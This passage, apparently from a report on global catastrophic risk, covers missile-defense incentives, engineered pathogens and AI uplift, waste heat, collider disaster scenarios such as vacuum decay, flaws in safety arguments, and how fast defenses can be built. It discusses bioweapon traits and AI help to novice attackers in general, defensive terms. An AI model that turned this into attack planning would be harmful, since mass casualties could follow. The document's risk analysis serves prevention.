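Missile defense could give states a reason to build such arsenals, or to use the ones they have, because it can protect a country much better if that country strikes first. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles and 1,000 interceptors, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. If one country waits for the other to attack, about 500 missiles get through. If it strikes first and destroys 90 percent of its rival's missiles, it can aim ten interceptors at each of the remaining 100. The expected number of hits is then 100 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1.

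MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a state that expects its rival to develop an effective missile defense might attack before the defense is ready. They also worry that a technology explosion could quickly change which country is more powerful, giving the current leader a reason to fight while it is still ahead.

Biological defenses can have a similar effect. One reason for states not to use contagious weapons is that the disease might spread back to their own people. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives the example of a country that builds impenetrable walls against one neighbor and unintentionally removes this fear for another, which has secretly stockpiled germs. The second neighbor can now attack much more safely because nobody can carry the disease back across the walls. The essay suggests that an alliance between the two countries might have been a better investment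 than the walls.

Improving defenses may increase the danger before reducing it, even if nobody uses them as cover for an attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and wars are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less costly. That last result fits wars of conquest, where the winner takes something and stops, but even a short war could be catastrophic if it released a plague. A protector that improves defenses should still be wary of stopping halfway, and of finishing one country's defenses years before its rival's.

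### Engineered pathogens

A germ can do harm on the scale of a war at little cost to the attacker, because infected people spread it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that engineered germs could spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment, stay dormant longer and kill almost everyone they infect. They write that, without very substantial preparation, a single release could kill most people on Earth. Such a germ would have nearly every dangerous trait at once. Each trait exists somewhere in nature, but that doesn't mean anyone could combine them, and an attacker could not easily test the result.

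Evidence on how many people could carry out such an attack is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model that outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It also cites a survey that found safeguards in only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools. Early studies found that AI gave novices little or no help, but a more recent one found that it helped them substantially with harmless tasks that resemble weapons work. Some experts think novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and materials and to do the laboratory work. Models have improved since these studies, so the number of people capable of an attack is probably growing, but nobody has published a good estimate of how quickly.

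In remarks quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doesn't expect biological attacks to happen as soon as they become widely possible. But he sees a serious risk of a major attack, potentially with millions of casualties or more, once the small chances add up across millions of people and a few years. If a million people could each launch an attack and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack within three years would be about 95 percent.

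Amodei also believes that biology favors the attacker. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes his argument that germs spread rapidly on their own, while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment. How much AI adds to biological risk overall is still very uncertain, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

AI helps defenders too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes programs that identify dangerous genetic sequences, choose better places to sample wastewater and predict which mutations will let a virus escape existing immunity. These tools could bring earlier warnings, but they work less well where surveillance is patchy or where the germ resembles nothing in the reference databases, which could be true of an engineered germ.

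Defenders against a pathogen can succeed without stopping every infection, an advantage they lack against missiles. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once more than two thirds of the population is fully protected. If each would infect ten others, the threshold is 90 percent. Anything that makes infection less likely, such as cleaner indoor air, lowers the share who need a vaccine. The attacker's advantage in biology therefore comes largely from surprise, and could be much smaller if protection were in place beforehand.

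Extinction would be much harder to cause than a terrible pandemic. Vermeer calculates that a germ that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Vermeer's team thought a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but an attacker would have difficulty reaching communities that had isolated themselves when they saw what was happening. To kill them, the attacker would have to keep working after society had collapsed, which few human groups could do. Mirror bacteria might be an exception, since they could persist in soil and wildlife around the survivors.

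### Waste heat

An industrial explosion could also do enormous harm without any weapons. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as Earth receives from sunlight, the planet would warm by around 25°C.

Their estimate fits half of the sunlight that Earth *absorbs* much better than half of the sunlight that reaches it. On average, each square meter of the planet receives about 340 watts of sunlight, absorbs about 240 and reflects the rest. A planet's temperature is proportional to the fourth root of the heat it radiates, so adding half of the absorbed amount multiplies the temperature by 1.5^(1/4), or about 1.107. This raises Earth's effective temperature, as seen from space, from 255 to 282 kelvin, a warming of 27 degrees. Adding half of the incoming amount would warm it by about 37 degrees.

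Both figures are probably far too low for the surface, because the calculation leaves out the extra water vapor in a hotter atmosphere. Climate physicists estimate that a planet with oceans can lose only about 300 watts per square meter through a very steamy atmosphere. If Earth took in 50% more heat than it now absorbs from sunlight, it would have to lose about 360 watts per square meter. It would keep heating until the oceans boiled away, killing everyone still on Earth.

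Heating from energy use would build up gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse put present energy use at about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it would have to grow about 3,500-fold to equal half of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If energy use doubled every two and a half years, that would take almost 30 years, and the warming would be measurable long before then. The problem would be getting every country to stop, as in Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario. A protector could make stopping cheaper by moving heavy industry into space or by relying on solar power, which adds much less heat because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

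### At technological maturity

*The offense-defense balance rarely changes* argues that history offers little evidence of large shifts in this balance, even during technological revolutions. But that record has the same survivorship bias as the draws from Bostrom's urn, since nobody would be left to study a shift that had killed everyone. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* suggests the balance stays stable because states copy each other's weapons, so no attacker keeps a lead for long. However, copying a weapon lets a country retaliate but doesn't protect its people from attack, and the threat of retaliation won't deter someone who wants everyone to die.

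The same post describes a weakness that copying would not fix. People need air, water and food, while some attackers might not. If a machine made the atmosphere unbreathable, people could survive only in sealed environments, at enormous cost. Vermeer's team found a related danger in certain industrial gases that trap heat much more strongly than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tons, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An advanced civilization might detect these gases early and remove them, so this danger may not last until technological maturity.

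The attacker's advantage looks more durable for nuclear weapons. Fission releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, whereas the strength of ordinary solids depends on chemical bonds. No wall of such material could protect a city from a bomb that went off inside it, however good the engineering. Defenders would have to find the bomb first, destroy it on the way, or live farther apart. Biological weapons are harder to judge, because defenders at technological maturity might have filtered air everywhere and monitors that detect any unfamiliar germ, but attackers would also have more effective germs.

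If a weapon keeps its advantage, a much richer defender can still stop it. If each dollar of attack costs $100 to stop, a protector with 99.9 percent of the world's industry could afford to defend against rivals with the remaining 0.1 percent, but not if their share rose above about 1 percent. To stay safe, it would have to limit how much industry others controlled or monitor how they used it, for as long as the weapon kept its advantage. Two rival governments, each with its own aligned superintelligence, could not both have 99 percent, so they would have to depend on deterrence or on inspecting each other's factories.

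A protector could also reduce the harm from a successful attack. It might build sealed, self-sufficient settlements far from any target, each with a few thousand people. These would cost far less than protecting every city, and they could prevent a mass killing from becoming human extinction if the weapon doesn't spread by itself. People outside the settlements would still be safe only if the weapon were never used.

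## Experiments that create conditions nature has not tested

A physics experiment might do more damage than any weapon, even if everyone involved meant well. This is why Bostrom uses one to illustrate his accidental Type 0 vulnerability. Physicists have had to consider several times whether a planned experiment could destroy the world. They could not safely find out with a trial run, so they relied on calculations and on evidence from what had already happened in nature.

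### Two nuclear calculations

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, and to other physicists. They concluded that it would not happen, and the Trinity test of July 1945 did not start such a reaction.

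Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946. Fusion between nitrogen nuclei would heat the air, while electrons would cool it by emitting radiation, which would escape through the transparent air. The reaction could spread only if the heating outpaced the cooling. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists pessimistically assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The three still wanted more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.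 In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood confirmed that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction. The oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

The Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons, when its designers had calculated about 6. Only about 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope they were counting on, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Fast neutrons split the rest, which they had assumed was inert, and produced more fuel. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and a Japanese fisherman died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on very unlikely disasters, calls this a failure of the model. The designers understood the underlying physics but left an important reaction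 out of their description of the bomb.

Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately overestimated the danger, so many possible mistakes would not have changed their conclusion. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted the most accurate yield estimate they could get, so an omission directly affected their result. Their estimate was off by a factor of about 2.5, larger than the narrowest margin in the ignition calculation. But that margin applied only at temperatures those bombs couldn't produce over a large enough volume.

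### Three accelerator scenarios

A particle accelerator collides particles at nearly the speed of light, which concentrates energy in a tiny volume, but the total energy is small. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues remark in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that if total energy were what mattered, hitting a fastball would be a far more dangerous experiment.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island collides gold nuclei. In 1999, shortly before it started up, people asked whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a letter to reassure them but added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collider might produce strangelets, small lumps of the strange matter in Bostrom's example. Wilczek did not think a strangelet disaster was plausible, but the press took up the story. Brookhaven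 National Laboratory, which runs RHIC, had Wilczek and three other physicists review the dangers.

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark, and it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, which are positive, and absorb them. It could keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth. Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions for this:

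1. Strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm.
3. A collision can produce such a lump.
4. Its most stable form has a negative charge.

They consider each of these unlikely. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and be harmless.

The possibility of creating black holes became a more serious question with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva. Under standard theory, gravity is far too weak to form a black hole in an accelerator. But in some theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, these should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. One that didn't evaporate might sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it.

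In the third scenario, an experiment triggers vacuum decay, a change in empty space itself. Physicists think of the vacuum as the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space, but the present vacuum might be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If something knocked a small region into a lower-energy state, that region would expand at nearly the speed of light. The properties of particles inside it would change so much that apparently no life could survive.

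### What cosmic rays have already tested

The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and each other. The most energetic produce collisions of more than 100 trillion electronvolts (TeV) when they hit the atmosphere, whereas the Large Hadron Collider's design maximum is 14 TeV. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, they should have done so already.

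Jaffe and colleagues worked this out for the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Fast iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei on its surface about 60 billion times a second, or about 10²⁸ times in 5 billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. RHIC's planned ten years of operation would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions.

For vacuum decay, physicists count all the cosmic-ray collisions whose effects could have reached Earth by now. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated their number in 1983. In an updated count, Jaffe and colleagues found that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei have reached RHIC's energies. If each had more than about a 10⁻⁴⁷ chance of starting vacuum decay, one of them would probably have done so. Multiplying that chance by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions limits the risk from the machine to about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than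 iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two gold nuclei are about 10 billion times rarer. Counting only those collisions raises the limit to about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

These limits depend on how closely the natural collisions match the artificial ones. The Russian physicist Lev Okun, who worked on vacuum decay in the 1970s, recalls in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* that he first reassured himself that every possible collision had already happened in the early universe, but was then told, "Nobody had collided two nuclei of lead."

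The products of cosmic-ray and collider collisions also differ in speed. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving very fast and may break up or fly straight through. Two accelerator beams meet head-on, so their products can be slow enough for Earth's gravity to hold them. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which sometimes leave slow products. They argued that dangerous strangelets made this way would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Since supernovae are rare, they concluded that the risk from RHIC had to be below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. But Jaffe and colleagues note that a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth and still decay long before it reached a star. They thought this required contrived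 assumptions, and they relied mainly on theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets wouldn't form at all.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addresses the speed problem with several arguments. It first gives reasons to think that microscopic black holes evaporate. If they don't, most would start out with an electric charge, and a charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so both would have been exposed to such black holes for billions of years. A black hole that lost its charge could pass through, but it could lose its charge only by a quantum process much like evaporation, so one that can't evaporate should stay charged.

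If stable, neutral black holes do exist, those made by cosmic rays would fly through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, would stop them. How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance below which gravity is unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 200 angstroms (20 billionths of a meter), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 15 angstroms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that have survived for a billion years or more. These two ranges cover every possible distance.

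CERN, which runs the LHC, relied on this work in its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) and found no basis for concern. That conclusion doesn't automatically carry over to more powerful colliders, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider.

### Correcting for survivorship

The Earth's survival, like humanity's record with inventions, is poor evidence of safety because only survivors can inspect it. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoid this problem by looking at objects whose loss people could have survived. None of the other planets has collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old.

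Astronomers can't look for regions destroyed by vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light arrives at the same time as the light from whatever it has destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the fact that the Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would have lasted that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that a given place suffers a natural catastrophe of this kind less than about once in a billion years. Combining this with an estimate from Jaffe and colleagues that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

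The physicist Adrian Kent criticized the first version of this argument in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He pointed out that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. A planet's chance of lasting another billion years therefore doesn't depend on when it formed, so its formation date isn't evidence of how common such disasters are. This objection holds for asteroids and black holes, but an earlier vacuum bubble would have prevented the Earth from forming at all. The Earth's formation date is therefore evidence about vacuum decay, and the revised paper uses it mainly for that purpose.

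Kent's other objections are harder to answer. Under more cautious assumptions, nature would trigger disasters only ten times as often as accelerators would, so the limit would be 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Kent also denies that 10⁻¹² is reassuringly small. With 8 billion people alive, that yearly risk amounts to less than one expected death per century, but this figure leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

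### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculated risk is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for "the safety argument is sound." The total risk is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report estimates only P(X|A). Suppose that figure is 10⁻⁹, that the argument has a 10⁻³ chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a 10⁻⁴ chance of disaster. The first term is about 10⁻⁹. The second is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷, which is a hundred times larger. For 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 800. Refining the original calculation to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total.

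A 10⁻³ chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. One study cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if they all received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 10⁻⁴ chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, far more than the risk they calculated. RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case ignored survivorship bias.

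Theory can also change. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) notes that advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for saying that accelerators of the time couldn't make black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports that Mangano later spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. When an estimate is that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

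The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. A mistake in a safety proof doesn't make the experiment dangerous, and Jaffe and colleagues make the same point about the gaps in the cosmic-ray limits. The flaws found so far were harmless, which suggests that the probability is low. But only a few have been found, and this record has the same survivorship problem.

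Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that one can fail without the others. If three arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's approach has this strength, because their evidence from old stars would still count even if everything physicists believe about black-hole evaporation were wrong.

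### Whether empty space is stable

Physicists can calculate whether the vacuum is stable if they assume that the Standard Model, their current theory, holds at energies far beyond those tested in experiments. The answer depends heavily on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, a November 2026 review, complete stability requires a mass below 171.53 ± 0.42 billion electronvolts (GeV). *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured value as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, so metastability looks more likely but stability remains possible. According to *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026), a more precise measurement, 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV, would have to be wrong by 5.1 standard deviations for the vacuum to be stable. But this result depends on how physicists define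 and extract the mass, and undiscovered particles could make the vacuum stable whatever the mass is.

Even if the vacuum is metastable, it should last much longer than the present age of the universe unless something disturbs it. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023; updated in 2026 with help from Claude and ChatGPT) examines what could do so. Triggering decay would require packing about 1,000 Higgs bosons into a region billions of times smaller than a proton. This might take only about 500 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram person one meter, but concentrating that energy in such a small region would be difficult.

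Two colliding particles almost never turn into the right group of 1,000. Strumia puts the odds against it at very roughly e¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, while even his most generous estimate of the number of high-energy cosmic-ray collisions is below e¹⁶⁰. Ordinary colliders are therefore safe in this respect, even at enormous energies. But the cosmic-ray argument is weaker for a machine that collides 1,000 well-aimed particles at once. Strumia finds that cosmic rays never collided in such numbers at the necessary energies, so their failure to trigger vacuum decay doesn't show that such a machine couldn't. The heat of the early universe isn't a good test either, because it would have helped to stabilize the vacuum.

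Strumia calls his own designs for such a machine "futuristic and unrealistic." One would need well over 1,000 colliders working together, with beams more than 100,000 times as energetic as the LHC's.

Physicists disagree sharply about whether any technology could trigger vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) wrote to 105 experts and received 20 replies. On average, respondents put the probability that the vacuum is metastable at 45.6 percent. Asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable, 11 said there was no chance and five put the chance at 90 percent or more. The paper gives the average as 18.8 percent, but the answers it describes imply at least 25 percent, a small example of the calculation errors that worry Ord and colleagues.

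Four of the 11 argued that decay would already have happened if anything could trigger it. Strumia's analysis makes that a weak argument. The five at the other end argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything physics allows, but this assumes that physics allows a workable trigger. Stone and colleagues stress that the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned machines. Some experts refused to take part because they feared the press would suggest otherwise.

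### What superintelligent physics would change

Higher energy alone would not soon take experiments outside the range that nature has tested. Hut and Rees concluded that even proton collisions at 10⁸ TeV, about 7 million times the LHC's maximum, had happened often enough in nature to count as safe. But there is less evidence at the top of the range. They estimated about 100,000 collisions between cosmic rays of the highest energies, and *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes* (2018) lowers this to a few thousand using newer data. A few thousand harmless collisions are weak evidence that a machine producing a billion would be safe. Strumia thinks the number of natural collisions could be vastly higher, because cosmic rays may collide much more often near the objects that produce them.

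New kinds of experiment are a bigger concern than higher energies. A superintelligence could design machines that combine particles in numbers and arrangements that never occur in nature. Because there would be no natural record to consult, any assessment of their safety would depend on theory.

Theory would improve too. Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into mistakes in calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. A superintelligence could make calculation mistakes very rare by having computers check its proofs, and it could compare thousands of models. Mistakes in theory are harder to remove by thinking. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Checking his arithmetic would not have corrected the estimate, which was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within.

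Suppose mistakes in theory, model and calculation each have a 10⁻³ chance of occurring when people do the work. If a superintelligence makes calculation mistakes a thousand times rarer and model mistakes a hundred times rarer, but theory mistakes stay as common, the total chance of a flaw falls only from about 0.3 percent to 0.1 percent. Faster research could easily cancel this gain. If each new kind of experiment carries a risk of 10⁻⁷ from hidden flaws, a thousand of them carry a combined risk of about 10⁻⁴.

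Proceeding in small steps helps when harm grows gradually, but is less reliable when there is a threshold. In one of Strumia's simulations, a set of beams has no lasting effect at strength 90 but starts vacuum decay at strength 100. A team that had run the beams safely at 90 might see no reason to stop increasing the strength.

Better physics could also show that vacuum decay is not a danger. Strumia notes that a new collider could measure the top quark's mass much more precisely, using collisions far less energetic than those nature has already produced. By studying collisions between a few particles, physicists could also learn how much energy a decaying vacuum would release, without creating a bubble. A protector that did this work might rule out vacuum decay before anyone could build a machine to cause it.

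### Why no defense could come later

A stable black hole or a strangelet would destroy one planet, and self-sufficient settlements elsewhere could survive. Vacuum decay would reach those settlements too, because it would spread as a bubble at almost the speed of light. People could not outrun the bubble and would normally get no warning. *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025) considers an exception, in which matter slows the bubble enough for light or neutrinos to arrive first. People would then have some warning, but they still could not stop the bubble.

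Strumia speculates that intense particle beams pressing on the bubble from all sides might hold it back and perhaps let people use it as an energy source. The beams would have to be in place before the bubble formed, and in one of his examples they would have to contain it while it was still smaller than a proton. He says such control is "not established," but the possible energy source could still give someone a reason to try.

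All the protection therefore has to come before the experiment. The size of the necessary machines provides some for now. Experts in the survey by Stone and colleagues suggested accelerators as large as the Sun, which nobody could build in secret. If cheaper designs proved possible and the vacuum was metastable, people would have to prevent the experiment for as long as anyone could perform it.

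## How long a defense takes once a hazard is known

Vacuum decay would leave nobody time to respond. With most other hazards, people could build a defense after learning of the danger. Whether the defense was ready in time would depend on which parts of the work a superintelligence could speed up.

### Six steps

Somebody has to recognize the hazard and design, test, manufacture and install a countermeasure, and people have to accept it. The COVID-19 vaccines went through these steps faster than any vaccine before them.

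| Step | What happened with COVID-19 | How much intelligence shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize | China reported unexplained pneumonia on December 31, 2019, and scientists published the virus's genome on January 11 | Partly, since somebody has to collect samples |
| Design | Moderna chose its vaccine's genetic sequence in two days | Almost entirely |
| Test | Moderna's first volunteer got a dose in March 2020, and US regulators authorized the vaccine in December | Partly, since immune responses take weeks |
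| Manufacture | Factories made about 11 billion doses of all vaccines by the end of 2021 | Somewhat, through better methods |
| Install | By then about half the world's people had a full first course, but under a tenth of people in low-income countries had even one dose | Little, without more workers or robots |
| Accept | In May 2023, nearly a fifth of Americans still had not had a dose | Little, unless people trust the advice |

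Moderna's design work took two of the roughly 340 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the vaccine's authorization, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. A superintelligence would probably have saved more than that by planning better trials and finding quicker ways to make the doses.

Regulators can do some of the testing before an outbreak. Flu vaccine makers change the strains every year without repeating large trials, because regulators already trust the method. If regulators treated other kinds of vaccine this way, a vaccine against a new germ would need much less testing.

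Political decisions are harder to prepare in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis running ten times faster and lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been given only 24 hours to decide. Superintelligent advisers could explain the options quickly, but leaders would still need time to understand and trust what they heard.

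### The exposure window

Suppose that at today's pace, misusing a discovery takes five years of design work and nothing else. Defending against it takes one year of design and three years of production. If both sides start together, the defense is ready after four years, a year before the attack.

If design becomes ten times faster and production doesn't change, the attack is ready after 0.5 years and the defense after 3.1, which leaves an exposure window of 2.6 years. The same speedup saves the attacker 4.5 years and the defender only 0.9, because design was all of the attacker's work and only a quarter of the defender's.

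If the attacker also needs three years to build something, such as a factory, the attack takes 3.5 years and the defense is first again. In general, if design is *s* times faster and the attacker needs *C* years of construction, the window in years is

3 − *C* − 4/*s*

A negative result means that the defense comes first.

| Speed of design | Attack needs no construction | Attack needs three years of construction |
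|---|---|---|
| Today's | Defense first by 1 year | Defense first by 4 years |
| 2 times faster | Exposed for 1 year | Defense first by 2 years |
| 10 times faster | Exposed for 2.6 years | Defense first by 5 months |
| 100 times faster | Exposed for almost 3 years | Defense first by 2 weeks |

Most of the harm comes from the first increases in design speed. Doubling the speed turns a one-year lead for the defense into a one-year window for attack, whereas going from ten times to a hundred times adds only about four months to that window. If the attack requires construction, the defense stays ahead at any design speed, but with a lead of two weeks, a single late shipment could let the attack arrive first. Rules that slow access to dangerous equipment therefore become more valuable as design gets faster.

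A catastrophe is possible but not certain during an exposure window. If the undefended hazard has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the total chance over a window of 2.6 years is about 27 percent.

The defender could close this window by starting 2.6 years before the attacker. A protector that controls research could do so by withholding the discovery until the defense is in place. Without that control, it would have to stay 2.6 years ahead of everyone else. At ten times today's speed, that lead equals 26 years of design work at today's pace.

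Stockpiling instead eliminates production time. If the defender has already made everything it needs except the final design, the defense takes 0.1 years and is ready almost five months before the attack.

Even a partial stockpile can help a lot against a germ whose outbreak shrinks once two thirds of people have full protection. Factories that need three years to supply everyone will reach two thirds in two years, which cuts the window from 2.6 years to 1.6. If a stockpile already covers half the population, the factories need only six months to supply another sixth, and the window falls to about five weeks.

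### Slow work on each side

These results hold only if the defense involves more slow work than the attack. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this is true of some threats. They expect threats and defenses to keep pace with each other in mostly digital fields such as computer security, although slow human organizations might still hold defenders back. In other fields, they expect defenses to depend more than threats on physical work that AI is less able to speed up. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to make the vaccines and give them to each person individually.

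The virus example is convincing about manufacture and installation, because an attacker has to do almost none of either once the first people are infected. It is less convincing about the earlier steps, because the attacker still has to make the first batch and may have to test whether it spreads. If this laboratory work takes a year, it shortens the exposure window by a year.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why society might have more time. AI might become superhuman in fields like mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, and slow experiments and scarce materials might limit even a generally superhuman AI. AI could also help institutions respond faster. But they note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so many preparations have to start before the acceleration begins.

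Production might speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for a new power plant or high-tech factory at one to three years, excluding permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If production in the example took ten months instead of three years, the window would fall from 2.6 years to about five months. That is optimistic, because Tesla's ten months covered only building the factory, not making anything in it. But a protector with many robots might do better, and in the example production has to take less than five months for the defense to win.

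### Biological defenses that can come first

The US government has spent most of its budget for medical countermeasures on drugs and vaccines that each target one germ. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* calls this approach "one bug, one drug" and says that developing each product often takes years and costs billions of dollars.

G7 governments have backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic germ. That would be about three times as fast as for COVID-19, but an outbreak could still spread widely before then. If cases doubled every three days, as they did in some cities in early 2020, one case could in principle become more than eight billion in 99 days. In practice, the spread would slow as people stayed home and fewer were left to infect. Even so, people would need some other protection until a vaccine was available.

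RAND (2025) examines three scenarios that could defeat current US biodefenses. In the "fast" scenario, a lethal germ spreads from person to person before medicines are ready, and RAND proposes respirators and cleaner air. In the "silent" scenario, the germ spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and RAND proposes sensors that can detect an unfamiliar germ. In the "saturating" scenario, the germ multiplies and persists in the environment, as mirror bacteria might, and RAND proposes safe zones with protective equipment.

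People can make respirators before they know anything about the germ. RAND uses the example of the elastomeric half-mask, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted one cuts the contaminants the wearer inhales by a factor of ten. At about $30 each, one for every American would cost roughly $10 billion. Buying them in advance is better than waiting for an outbreak. In March 2020, the US health department said that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion disposable respirators in a year, and its stockpile held about 1 percent of that number.

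Cleaner indoor air protects people who forget or refuse to wear masks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises aiming for at least five changes of clean air an hour. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of floating germs is inversely proportional to their removal rate, so going from one air change an hour to five cuts it by 80 percent. A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter removes at least 99.97 percent of particles of the size that is hardest to catch, and it works even on germs no one has seen before.

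Far-ultraviolet light could clean air much faster. At a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, it damages germs but hardly gets past the dead outer layer of human skin, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2022 the medical physicist Ewan Eadie and colleagues released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with about three air changes an hour. The lamps cut the number of airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent, as much as adding 184 air changes an hour would. The result is for one kind of bacterium in a test chamber. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs. Making and installing enough lamps for most of the world's buildings would take years, so they are useful mainly if people install them before a hazard appears.

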